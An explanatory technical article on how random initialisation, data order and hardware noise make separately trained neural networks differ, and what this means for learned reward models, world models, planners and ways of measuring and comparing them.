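# How random initialisation changes trained neural networks, and what this means for learned reward models and world models

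## Training runs, seeds, reward models and world models

Training a neural network twice on the same data with the same recipe usually produces two different networks, because chance enters the process at several points, most obviously in the random numbers the network starts with. The two networks can do equally well on a standard test and still respond differently to a particular input. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models, which are networks that score a chatbot's answers, on the same data with the same settings. The models differed only in their last layer, but the scores they gave one correct answer to the question of who created Superman varied widely.

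Random differences between training runs matter more when another system optimises for a network's scores than when people only read them. Developers use reward models to train chatbots, and robots and other agents plan using world models, which predict the results of actions. In both cases a second system searches for whatever the network rates highly, so the accidents of one training run can affect how that system behaves.

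### What happens in a training run

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output. It has many adjustable numbers, called weights. A loss function measures how far the output is from the desired one. Gradient descent calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Each step normally uses a small batch of examples, and training repeats the step many thousands of times. A training run is one execution of the whole procedure.

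Gradient descent needs somewhere to start. If all the weights in a layer began equal, its units would receive identical updates and stay copies of one another, so practitioners draw the weights at random. The usual draw is from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and a variance that depends on n, the number of inputs to the layer:

w ~ N(0, 2/n)

The formula above sets the variance of the starting weights to 2/n, which keeps signals at a steady size as they pass through the network. Each unit adds up n products of a weight and an input, so the variance of its sum is n times the variance of the weights times the average squared input. The most common type of unit passes on positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero, which halves the average square. Each layer therefore multiplies the average squared signal by n × 2/n × 1/2 = 1. In a layer with 2,048 inputs, a typical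 starting weight is about 0.03 above or below zero.

A random number generator supplies these draws. It is a deterministic program that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called the seed. A developer who fixes the seed gets the same initial weights each time.

### Where chance enters

Initial weights are only one source of randomness in training. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list several others. The training examples are shuffled. Image training often flips or crops each picture at random (data augmentation), and many recipes switch off random units at each step (dropout). The hardware also adds variation, because a graphics processor adds long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can change from run to run. Since computers round every result, a different order can give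 a slightly different total. Seeds don't control this variation. Developers can only turn it off, which made the operations about 15% slower in Summers and Dinneen's tests.

Hardware arithmetic alone is enough to make two training runs diverge. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) found that, with all other randomness removed, runs on CPUs gave identical predictions, while on GPUs the weights diverged within 100 steps.

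Researchers measure how much each source of variation contributes by varying it and holding the rest fixed. Summers and Dinneen did this with a small image classifier, training it 100 times per source. Changing only the initial weights gave a standard deviation in test accuracy of 0.23 percentage points. Data order gave 0.25, hardware arithmetic 0.22, and everything together 0.26, so the combined variation is much less than the sum of the separate contributions. Summers and Dinneen's explanation is that training magnifies any difference, even a change in the last digit of one weight, to roughly the same final size. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports a similar result for long runs. After 64 passes through the data, varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, against 0.160 for all sources. After a single pass,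 any one source gave 25 to 40% less variation than all of them together.

The sources of randomness rank more clearly in image generators. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained many copies of one generator and scored each by how closely the statistics of its images matched those of real photographs. The generator learns by turning noise into pictures, and every training step draws fresh noise. Varying only this noise reproduced 77% of the full spread in scores between runs, compared with 67% for initial weights and 51% for data order. Hardware arithmetic made the final weights differ between runs by 5 to 6% of their overall size, but the standard deviation of the scores was only 0.047, compared with 0.438 when everything else varied.

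The hardware result seems to conflict with the one from 2021, but the networks, training methods and scores all differ, so each may be right for its own setting. The experiments all show that initial weights are a major source of variation, and that fixing them does not make two runs alike.

The word "seed" can also refer to different sources of randomness in different experiments. In Dufour and colleagues' main comparison, one seed sets the initial weights, the data order and the training noise. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), which concerns language models that also take images, reports results over three seeds, but the seed controlled only the initial weights and dropout. A separate generator shuffled the data into the same order for all three runs. The reported spread is therefore probably smaller than full retraining would produce.

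### Starting from a pretrained network

Most developers of language systems start with a network already trained on a huge general collection of text (pretraining) and train it further on a smaller dataset for one task (fine-tuning). The initialisation for fine-tuning is therefore the set of pretrained weights instead of random ones. Those weights are still partly the result of chance in the pretraining run, including its own random initialisation.

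Training a reward model from a language model involves two seeds, one for pretraining and one for fine-tuning. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in the pretraining seed, which set both the initial weights and the sample of text. Few research groups can afford this. Most download one pretrained network and vary only the fine-tuning seed, which randomises much less. *CRISP* (2026), a reward model for culturally appropriate answers, is a typical example. Its developers added one randomly initialised layer to an existing language model and then trained the whole network. In Banerjee and colleagues' models, such a layer has 2,048 weights, while the network beneath it has about two billion.

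The fine-tuning seed still has a noticeable effect in practice. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) recommends running several seeds on the best few settings, because a lucky run can give a better final model.

### Reward models and policies

A good answer is hard to define in a formula but fairly easy to recognise. Developers therefore show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model on the choices. The standard method assumes that each response has a hidden positive strength p, and that a judge prefers A to B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). This is the Bradley–Terry model. Writing each strength as e^r, where r is a score that can take any value, turns it into

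P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The network computes the score r, and the loss on each pair is −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected one). If the network scores the chosen response two points higher, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the rejected response two points higher, the loss is 2.13, and gradient descent moves the scores toward the correct order.

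The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding five points to every response's score changes nothing. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the added amount can even differ from prompt to prompt. Two reward models can thus give the same answer very different scores and still agree on every comparison. Some of the spread in the Superman example could therefore be harmless, but not all of it, because Banerjee and colleagues found that the gaps between preferred and rejected responses also varied from model to model.

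The reward model then steers a policy, the system that chooses actions. Formally, a policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a chatbot the situation is the prompt and the action is the response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert gives the objective as

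maximise: average of r(prompt, response) − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

The KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and the developer chooses β to set how strongly training penalises that movement. A simpler method, best-of-n, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights.

### World models and planners

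A world model predicts what happens next. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, trace the idea in machine learning to an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which one module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Ha and Schmidhuber revived it in 2018 with agents that could learn entirely inside a simulation that a network had itself learned. Some researchers now use the term for large video generators too. The narrower sense is the useful one here: a world model is a function f that takes the current state and an action and returns a prediction of the next state,

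predicted next state = f(state, action)

To train a world model, developers record real sequences of states and actions. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted next state and the one that followed. The state is often a compressed numerical summary of a camera image, since predicting every pixel would be wasteful.

A planner uses these predictions to choose actions. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The planner starts with a candidate list of actions and feeds the first into the world model with the current state. It then feeds the predicted state back in with the second action, and repeats this to the end of the list. This chain of predictions is called a rollout. The planner compares the final predicted state with the goal and changes the actions to bring the two closer.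 It can do this by gradient descent, which adjusts the actions while the world model's weights stay fixed, or by a sampling method such as the cross-entropy method, which tries many lists, keeps the best, and draws new ones near them. A robot usually carries out only the first few actions before planning again from its new state.

### Why optimisation leads away from the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a network was trained on and those it later receives. Training constrains a network's outputs fairly well on inputs similar to the training data, but little or not at all on unfamiliar ones, so networks from two runs can differ more on unfamiliar inputs.

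A reward model learns from a fixed set of responses, but the policy then changes as training favours new responses that score well. A response can score well because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and the training algorithm cannot distinguish the two cases. Suppose sixteen responses are equally good and the reward model's errors on them are independent, with a standard deviation of one point. Best-of-16 will then pick a response whose score is, on average, nearly 1.8 points too high. Further training moves the policy towards responses that the reward model scores too highly.

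The KL penalty limits this movement but does not guarantee that the reward model's inputs resemble its training data. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the responses people compared often came from a system other than the starting policy. The reward model may therefore be scoring responses unlike those it was trained on even before optimisation begins.

World models have the same problem. Their training data often come from experts doing a task well, while a planner may try actions that no expert would. A rollout also feeds each prediction back in as input, so a small error at one step makes the next input slightly wrong. Agrawal and colleagues measured the result in a simulated maze. As gradient-based planning went on, the predicted distance to the goal fell while the real distance did not. The cross-entropy method showed practically no such gap, so the size of the problem depends a good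 deal on how the planner searches. They hypothesize that gradient descent moves more easily into states absent from the world model's training data.

The environment can also change independently of the planner. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), which presents a platform for comparing world models, found that mild changes to properties such as colour and shape sharply reduced planning success for most models. The size of the prediction error was a poor guide to which plans would fail.

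One response is to collect data from the states the planner reaches. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes running the planner in the real environment, adding its failures to the training data, and fine-tuning the world model on the mixture. This needs access to the environment or a good simulator, and it does not always work. When Agrawal and colleagues tried a similar method, gradient-based planning did not improve. They had more success training the world model on expert data with small perturbations, chosen to maximise the model's prediction error.

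## How the initial weights shape the trained network

A trained network still partly depends on its random initial weights for two reasons. The training data may leave part of the function undetermined, and that part then keeps its initial values. Training can also amplify a tiny early difference between two networks until they end up far apart.

### What the data leave undetermined

The smallest case has two weights, a and b. The model takes an input made of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and returns

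prediction = a·x₁ + b·x₂

Suppose the training set holds a single example, the input (1, 0) with label 1. The prediction for it is a, so the loss is ½(a − 1)² and the gradient for a is a − 1. With a step size of 0.1, each step closes a tenth of the gap between a and 1, and after 100 steps less than 0.003% of the original gap is left. The loss does not depend on b, so the gradient for b is zero and b keeps its initial value.

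The trained model therefore fits the training data perfectly whatever the seed. But at the new input (1, 1) it predicts 1 + b, where b still has its random initial value. If b started at 0.3, the prediction is 1.3, and if it started at −0.5, the prediction is 0.5. Models trained from different seeds give the same predictions whenever the second input number is zero, so a test set containing only such inputs cannot reveal the difference. Even a thousand more training examples of that kind would not help determine b, but one example with a non-zero second number would be enough.

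Part of the random initialisation can survive even when training changes both weights. If the one training input is (1, 1) instead, gradient descent changes a and b by equal amounts until they add up to 1, so the difference a − b keeps its starting value.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, derives the general rule for linear models. Take a model with d weights and n training examples, where d is larger than n. Draw each starting weight from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation α, the initialisation scale. Stack the training inputs as the rows of a matrix X, and put the labels in a vector y. The gradient of the squared loss is then Xᵀ(Xw − y), which is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Each step can move the weights only in directions that combinations of training inputs can produce, and the rest of the starting weights w₀ stays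 as it was. Training ends at

w = P_N w₀ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, where P_N = I − Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X

The matrix P_N is a projection. It removes from a vector everything that some combination of training inputs could produce and keeps the remainder. The second term in w is the same for every seed, so the prediction at a new input x varies only through the product of P_N x and w₀. That product is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian draws, each with variance α², and the weights in the sum are the entries of P_N x. The variance of the prediction across seeds is therefore

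variance = α² ||P_N x||²

The standard deviation at x is therefore the initialisation scale α times the length of the part of x that is absent from the training data. In the two-weight example, P_N sets the first number of an input to zero. The input (1, 1) becomes (0, 1), which has length 1, so the standard deviation there is α. The standard deviation is 4α at (1, 4) and zero at (5, 0).

The derivation assumes very small training steps and no weight decay. Young tested the formula on models with 60 weights and 20 training examples, training 256 copies at each initialisation scale. The measured variance matched the formula with a median error of 1.9% as α varied by a factor of about 300. Young argues that the spread across seeds is a poor measure of what the data leave unknown, because the developer chooses α.

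Starting weights are small, but their effects add up. In a layer with 2,048 inputs, the usual initialisation gives each weight a variance α² of 2/2,048. If the inputs have an average square of 1 and half of the input's squared length lies in undetermined directions, the output's variance is 1,024 × 2/2,048 = 1. Its standard deviation is therefore also 1, about 30 times the size of a typical starting weight. The last layer of a reward model is a linear model of this kind, which turns the outputs of the layers beneath it into a score.

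Inputs in real datasets usually vary at least slightly in every direction, but training is very slow along directions where they vary little. If we add a second training input, (0, 0.01), to the two-weight example, with a label that fits some correct value of b, the data determine b. But the gradient for b is only 0.0001 times the error in b. With a step size of 0.1, halving that error takes about 69,000 steps, so if training stops much earlier, b is still close to its starting value.

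### Wide networks and learned features

A neural network's output is not a linear function of its weights, but in a very wide network it comes close. When each layer has a huge number of units, training can change the output as much as it needs to while moving each weight only slightly. Over such small moves the output is almost a straight-line function of the weights. Theorists call this the kernel regime. In the limit of infinite width, with a squared loss, training turns the random starting function f₀ into

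f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

The function K measures how strongly a gradient step on one input changes the output at another, and in the limit it is the same for every seed. The formula takes the initial random function and adds a correction based on its errors on the training inputs. Where K(x, X) is close to zero, the correction is too, and the output stays close to its random starting value. Greater width therefore does not remove the influence of the initial weights. The two-weight model follows the same formula, with K equal to the dot product of the two inputs. At (1, 1), the starting output is a + b and the correction is 1 − a, which gives 1 + b again.

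Ordinary networks also learn features, meaning that training changes which patterns their hidden units respond to. The simplest version adds one more weight, v, to the two-weight model:

prediction = v·(a·x₁ + b·x₂)

The training example is still (1, 0) with label 1, so training has to make v·a equal to 1. The gradient for b is still zero, and the trained model predicts 1 + v·b at (1, 1). Suppose all three weights start at 0.1. Gradient descent raises a and v together to 1, and the prediction at (1, 1) becomes 1.1. The amount b adds to that prediction grows from 0.01 to 0.1 during training, although b does not change. If a and v start at −0.1 instead, both go to −1 and the prediction is 0.9.

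Feature learning can therefore enlarge the leftover part of the initial weights or reverse its sign, depending on how the other weights moved. No formula as simple as α² ||P_N x||² covers this case. There is some evidence that initialisation still matters more on inputs unlike the training data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* reports that 1,000 image classifiers differed more in true accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image, such as sketches, than on images like those in training. This fits an earlier analysis of a simple linear classifier, in which predictions outside the range of the training data depended more on initialisation. However, the 1,000 runs differed in more than their initial weights, so the result can't be attributed to initialisation alone.

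### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. In the two-weight model, it pulls b towards zero, so all seeds eventually give the same prediction at (1, 1), slightly below 1. This happens slowly. With a common weight decay setting of 0.0001 and a step size of 0.1, b takes about 69,000 steps to halve. Weight decay also pulls b towards zero whatever its correct value is, so if the correct value is 2, all seeds end up giving the same wrong prediction.

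The effect of weight decay is harder to interpret in deep networks. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* compares image classifiers trained with and without weight decay on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Two runs gave different answers on 8.4% of test images without weight decay and on 5.72% with it. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, disagreement fell from 32.2% to 26.8%. Error rates fell by nearly as much, from 8.4% to 6.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 31.4% to 26.7% on CIFAR-100. Two networks that both classify an image correctly give the same answer, so better accuracy may account for most of the drop in disagreement.

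Weight decay also does not distinguish between solutions of equal size. In the model with the extra weight v, the solutions a = v = 1 and a = v = −1 fit the data equally well and have the same penalty, so which one a run reaches depends on its initial weights.

### How training amplifies small differences

The same three-weight model shows how a tiny difference can grow. Let a and v both start at one millionth. Near zero, each step of size 0.1 multiplies them by about 1.1, so after roughly 150 steps they are close to 1. If they start at minus one millionth, they end close to −1. The difference in each weight has grown from two millionths to about 2, and with b at 0.1 the predictions at (1, 1) are 1.1 and 0.9. In a linear model with a squared loss, by contrast, gradient descent with a suitable step size never moves two sets of weights further apart.

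Summers and Dinneen found the same contrast in real classifiers. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 twice with every source of randomness fixed, but changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount the computer could store. The two networks' accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 points after two, and 10.42 after three. Both finished at about 90% accuracy, but across many such runs, pairs of networks gave different answers on 10.6% of test images, compared with 10.7% when every source of randomness varied.

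The same one-bit change to a linear classifier altered none of its test predictions, and entirely new initial weights altered only 0.5% of them. This is what the variance formula would suggest, since 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each leave few directions undetermined. Adding one fully connected hidden layer made training sensitive enough that changing one bit led to 23.4% disagreement, close to the 24.9% from all sources together.

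### The spawn-and-perturb experiment

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured how this sensitivity changes during training. Their experiment has five steps:

1. Choose a starting network, either random or pretrained.
2. Train it up to a chosen step t.
3. Copy it, and slightly perturb the weights of one copy.
4. Train both copies to the end with the same batches, the same image augmentation and deterministic arithmetic.
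5. Compare the two finished networks.

Without a perturbation, the two copies were identical at the end of training, so any difference between them must come from the perturbation. Earlier experiments had given the copies different batches from step t onwards, which mixes the network's own sensitivity with the effect of continuing noise. Researchers can also control the size of a single perturbation. Kwok and colleagues state it relative to the size of the initial weights, and perturb the weights either in a random direction or in the direction of one extra gradient step.

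Their main measure of difference is the loss barrier. It compares the loss of the two finished networks, with weights w and w′, to the loss of blends of their weights:

barrier = the largest value, for s between 0 and 1, of L(s·w + (1 − s)·w′) − s·L(w) − (1 − s)·L(w′)

L is the loss on the training data, and s sets the proportions of the blend. The researchers compute the loss at 11 evenly spaced values of s. In the three-weight model, the solutions a = v = 1 and a = v = −1 both have zero loss. Halfway between them, a and v are both zero, so the model predicts 0 where the label is 1. The loss there is ½, so the barrier is also ½. When the barrier is zero, researchers usually say that the two networks lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss. Averaging their weights then gives another network that fits the training data.

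For a 20-layer classifier on CIFAR-10, a perturbation of 0.01% at the start of training reliably led to a large barrier. Kwok and colleagues then perturbed fewer and fewer weights. Changing a single weight was still enough, even though the change was well below the noise from hardware arithmetic.

The sensitivity fell quickly. The same perturbations led to much lower barriers when the researchers applied them 0.5% of the way through training, about 125 steps into a run of 25,000. By the halfway point, only very large perturbations, at 10% of the size of the initial weights, still produced a barrier. At the start, perturbations in either kind of direction led to high barriers, but later the direction mattered more.

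The three-weight model is too simple to describe how the gap grows in a real network. In the model, a tiny starting difference grows exponentially at first, as errors often do in chaotic systems. Kwok and colleagues looked for exponential growth during training, both in the barriers and in the distance between the weights, and did not find it.

Summers and Dinneen's results suggest a much longer sensitive period. They trained networks identically for part of a run and then let the random choices differ. The spread in final accuracy was nearly as large when the randomness began after 50 of 500 passes through the data as when it began at the start, and shrank only gradually with later starting points. However, Summers and Dinneen kept the noise going until the end and measured test accuracy, while Kwok and colleagues made one change and measured barriers. Two networks with no barrier between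 them can still differ on individual examples. A network may therefore settle into a basin early, while many of its individual predictions remain undetermined until much later.

### Reordered neurons

Two networks can compute the same function and still have a high barrier between them, because the order of the hidden units (neurons) in a layer is arbitrary. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of its input, x, with two hidden units of the common type that replaces negative values with zero. One unit receives x, the other receives −x, and the network adds their outputs.

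Swapping the two units along with their connections changes the incoming weights from (1, −1) to (−1, 1), but the network still computes the absolute value of x. The weights halfway between these are (0, 0), which give an output of zero for every input. There is therefore a high barrier between two networks that compute the same function. A layer of 32 units can be reordered in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways.

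Kwok and colleagues tested whether the barriers they found arose because the networks' units were ordered differently. They used a matching algorithm to reorder one network's units to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's, but this did not lower the barrier. A better algorithm might lower it, but the researchers think this is unlikely because the same method does lower barriers between networks that started from different weights.

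They also compared the outputs of the networks' last hidden block on the same images, using a similarity measure that does not depend on the order of the units. Networks with higher barriers between them had less similar outputs at this block. Together, the two tests suggest that the small perturbations led to networks that compute different things.

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared networks trained from different initial weights. The weight vectors of two such networks were almost perpendicular. The networks also made different predictions, so they were not just the same network with its hidden units reordered. Snapshots from a single training run made much more similar predictions, even when their weights were far apart.

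Networks from independent runs also differed more than networks from the same run on unfamiliar inputs. Fort and colleagues took classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. The spread in predicted probabilities, which is zero when predictions are identical, was 0.384 between independent runs and 0.153 within a run. The researchers also traced curved paths from one trained network to another along which accuracy stayed fairly constant while the predictions changed. Networks can therefore perform equally well on the data but compute different functions, even when such a path connects them.

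### Width, depth and warm-up

Some training settings make networks less sensitive to small changes. One is a longer warm-up (the initial period of training when the step size gradually rises to its full value). Kwok and colleagues lowered the barriers by extending warm-up from their standard 2% of training to 20%. Switching to an 8-layer network with wider layers and a similar total number of weights helped more than any other single change. The researchers speculate that this network behaves more like one in the kernel regime. Combining it with the longer warm-up helped further, but perturbations at the very start of training still produced barriers.

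Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight, made training more sensitive. The effects of batch size and weight decay are unclear because the paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on both.

The 8-layer network was both wider and shallower than the standard one, so its success does not show which change mattered. Summers and Dinneen varied only the width, and disagreement between runs fell from 40.8% at one eighth of the normal width to 3.8% at eight times that width. Changing a single bit was still enough to cause nearly all of this disagreement, 38.0% in the narrowest network and 3.8% in the widest. Wider networks therefore varied less between runs but were still sensitive to tiny changes. They were also more accurate, which alone would reduce disagreement.

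Summers and Dinneen also tried different step sizes, longer or shorter training, Adam, and a cap on the size of the gradient. None of these reduced the variation between runs without also reducing accuracy.

### Pretrained networks

Pretrained networks are usually much less sensitive to small perturbations than randomly initialised ones. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a 50-layer classifier on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning started from a late pretraining checkpoint, perturbations of up to 1% left no measurable barrier between the two copies, so they stayed in one basin. Training still amplified small differences, because the copies' weights moved apart by almost the same distance whether the perturbation was 0.001% or 1%. When fine-tuning started from a checkpoint only 0.24% of the way through pretraining, the network was nearly as sensitive as one trained from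 scratch.

More pretraining sometimes makes a model more sensitive to small changes in training, even as it makes the model better at a task. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERT, a language model with public checkpoints from throughout its pretraining, starting after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. The most heavily pretrained checkpoint gave the highest barriers on two tasks, which were judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The same checkpoint gave the best accuracy after fine-tuning, with 91% on the question task against 89% and 84% for the earlier ones.

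Kwok and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned OLMo, a language model with about a billion weights, on mathematics problems. A large image model that had gone through an extra round of training had barriers about ten times as high as its counterpart without it. They suggest that long pretraining may fit a model too closely to its pretraining data and make it brittle. They did not test this explanation, and each of their fine-tuning results averages only two runs.

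Reward models usually start from language models, so the results on language models are more relevant to them. Two fine-tuning runs may end in different basins even when they start from the same pretrained network.

### Initial weights or data order

Studies disagree about whether initial weights or data order contribute more to the differences between runs. Fort and colleagues varied each separately and found that initial weights had the larger effect on predictions, although data order mattered more at higher learning rates (larger training steps). *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* reports a similar result. On CPUs, where arithmetic adds no noise, two runs disagreed on 7.96% of test images when everything varied. Fixing only the data order left disagreement at 7.87%, while fixing only the initial weights reduced it to 5.74%.

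Other studies found that initial weights affect the trained network about as much as other sources of randomness in training. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance in measured performance as randomly resampling the training data, and about as much as data order. In Summers and Dinneen's comparison, varying each source alone led to between 10.5% and 10.7% disagreement between the trained networks' predictions. In a small language model, new initial weights led to 17.3% disagreement and changing a single bit led to 17.7%.

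Their explanation, that training magnifies any difference to roughly the same final size, may account for much of the conflict. Once one source of randomness has made two runs differ by that much, holding another source fixed does not reduce the difference. If training ends before the difference reaches that size, the size of the original difference still matters. In that case, new initial weights should have a larger effect than a new data order, because they change the whole network at once.

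The measurements fit this account fairly well. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, hardware noise alone led to 3.7% disagreement, a new data order to 5.74% and new initial weights to 7.87%. Larger disturbances had larger effects, which suggests that the smaller ones had not reached the maximum disagreement. In Summers and Dinneen's main experiment, changing one bit was enough to reach the maximum. On MNIST, an easier dataset of handwritten digits, changing one bit led to 0.30% disagreement, compared with 0.56% for all sources of randomness together.

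The length of training also matters. An experiment in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* multiplied a single starting weight by 1.001. In short runs, this led to disagreement on 7.0 to 7.5% of test images, compared with about 8.5% for a new seed. After 128 passes through the data, the figures were 5.14% and 5.19%. The same paper notes that the runs behind Fort and colleagues' ranking used a lower learning rate than is best for accuracy. That might have kept those runs below the ceiling, though none of these experiments tests this directly.

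These comparisons of a small change with new initial weights all used ordinary test data, so the result may not hold for unfamiliar inputs. Two runs that differ by one bit start with practically the same value for every weight, including any that the data never affect. In the two-weight model, they would give almost identical predictions at (1, 1), while two fresh draws of the initial weights would not. A one-bit change could therefore produce as much variation as a new initialisation on a standard test, but less on the unfamiliar inputs that a policy or planner may reach.

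## Measuring variation between training runs

How different two training runs appear depends on the measure. For example, two classifiers can have the same accuracy but label a fifth of the test examples differently.

### Scores, answers and rankings

The usual measure is the standard deviation of a test score over m runs,

s = √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (m − 1) )

where xᵢ is the score of run i and x̄ is the average. This measure misses whatever the score averages away. Suppose two classifiers each label 90 of 100 images correctly. Their scores are equal whether they make the same ten mistakes or fail on twenty different images.

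The disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which two networks give different answers. It is 0% in the first case and 20% in the second. Researchers can compute it without knowing the correct answers. However, it is always low for accurate networks, since two classifiers that are both 99% right cannot disagree on more than 2% of inputs.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

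κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two spam filters each mark 5% of messages as spam and agree on 92% of them. Two filters that marked 5% at random would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, so kappa is 0.16. If each filter marked half the messages, chance agreement would be 50% and the same 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84. Kappa therefore depends heavily on how common each answer is, which matters when comparing values across tasks or across language models trained from different seeds.

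Reward models give scores instead of labels, so researchers often compare how two models rank the same responses. Kendall's rank correlation takes the number of pairs that both models put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total. It ignores the size of the gaps between scores and counts every pair equally. If two reward models rank sixteen responses identically except that the top two are swapped, only one of the 120 pairs differs and the correlation is 0.98, but best-of-16 sampling picks a different response with each model. Researchers also have to compute the correlation within each prompt, because preference training leaves an arbitrary offset in each prompt's scores.

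Other measures compare the networks' hidden layers. Centred kernel alignment, a common one, runs the same inputs through both networks, calculates how similar each network's hidden activity is for every pair of inputs, and correlates the two resulting tables. Reordering the hidden units does not affect the result. But networks with similar hidden activity, or with a low loss barrier between them, can still have different outputs. Banerjee and colleagues' ten reward models shared every layer except the last, so their hidden activity was identical, yet their scores varied widely.

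### Comparing reward functions

Comparing two learned rewards by training a policy on each and watching what the policies do can be misleading. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The policy goes to A, as it should, but if A later becomes unreachable, the same reward leads it to C, the user's least preferred state. This method also doesn't separate faults in the reward from faults in the training algorithm, since either can produce a bad result.

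Comparing the reward values directly has its own problems, since very different values can lead to the same best policy. Multiplying every reward by a positive number does not change which policy is best, and neither does adding a constant in tasks that never end. Reward shaping is less obvious. Let Φ be any function of the state, and let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Over two steps, from s₀ to s₁ to s₂, the discounted total of the additions is

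γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The middle terms cancel. On a long path the first remaining term shrinks towards zero, which leaves −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, so actions cannot change it.

Gleave and colleagues' EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) removes all three effects. It first converts each reward function R to a standard form:

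C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A, all drawn independently at random. If shaping raises Φ(s) by one, R(s, a, s′) falls by one, but so does the average of R(s, A, S′), which the formula subtracts. The term γR(s′, A, S′) cancels Φ(s′) in the same way, and the last term removes constant offsets. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen sample of transitions, which removes scale, and turns it into a distance:

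distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Two rewards have distance 0 if they differ only in scale, offset and shaping, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites. For a chatbot, where the episode ends after one response, the calculation only involves subtracting the average score for each prompt from that prompt's scores, then correlating the two rewards' remaining scores.

A small EPIC distance also limits the harm from optimising the wrong reward. Gleave and colleagues prove that, judged by reward R_A, following the best policy for R_B instead of the best policy for R_A loses at most

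16 K ‖R_A‖₂ × distance / (1 − γ)

where ‖R_A‖₂ measures the overall size of the reward. K is large if either policy often makes transitions that are rare in the comparison sample. With γ at 0.99, the constant 16/(1 − γ) is already 1,600, so the guarantee is useful only for very small distances, and it weakens further when a policy seeks out unusual states.

Later work found two more limits. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that EPIC's random averages include transitions outside the training data, where a learned reward is inaccurate. Two reward models could therefore agree on every move a robot can make and still look different because they disagree on impossible ones. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of EPIC's type is sound, meaning that even when the distance between two rewards is small, a policy that is optimal for one can still do badly on the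 other, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. For example, suppose two rewards share a huge bonus that depends on a coin toss but are opposites in everything that actions can affect. Their correlation is close to 1, although the best policy for one is the worst for the other.

Ignoring scale is also wrong for most chatbot training, which uses a KL penalty. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty's coefficient, β, so two reward models with an EPIC distance of zero can still produce different policies.

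### Do lucky seeds exist?

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Keller Jordan trained a small CIFAR-10 image classifier 60,000 times at each of four training lengths, changing only the seed. After 64 passes through the data, the average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 points. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart, and some runs exceeded 95%, making over 10% fewer errors than average.

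To test whether the higher-scoring runs were really better, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves and compared each run's accuracy on both. After 4 passes, runs that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other, but after 64 passes this tendency had disappeared. The best 64-pass run on the first half was no better than average on the second, and the top quarter of runs beat the average there by only 0.02 points. Picking the best of these runs would therefore have barely improved accuracy on new images.

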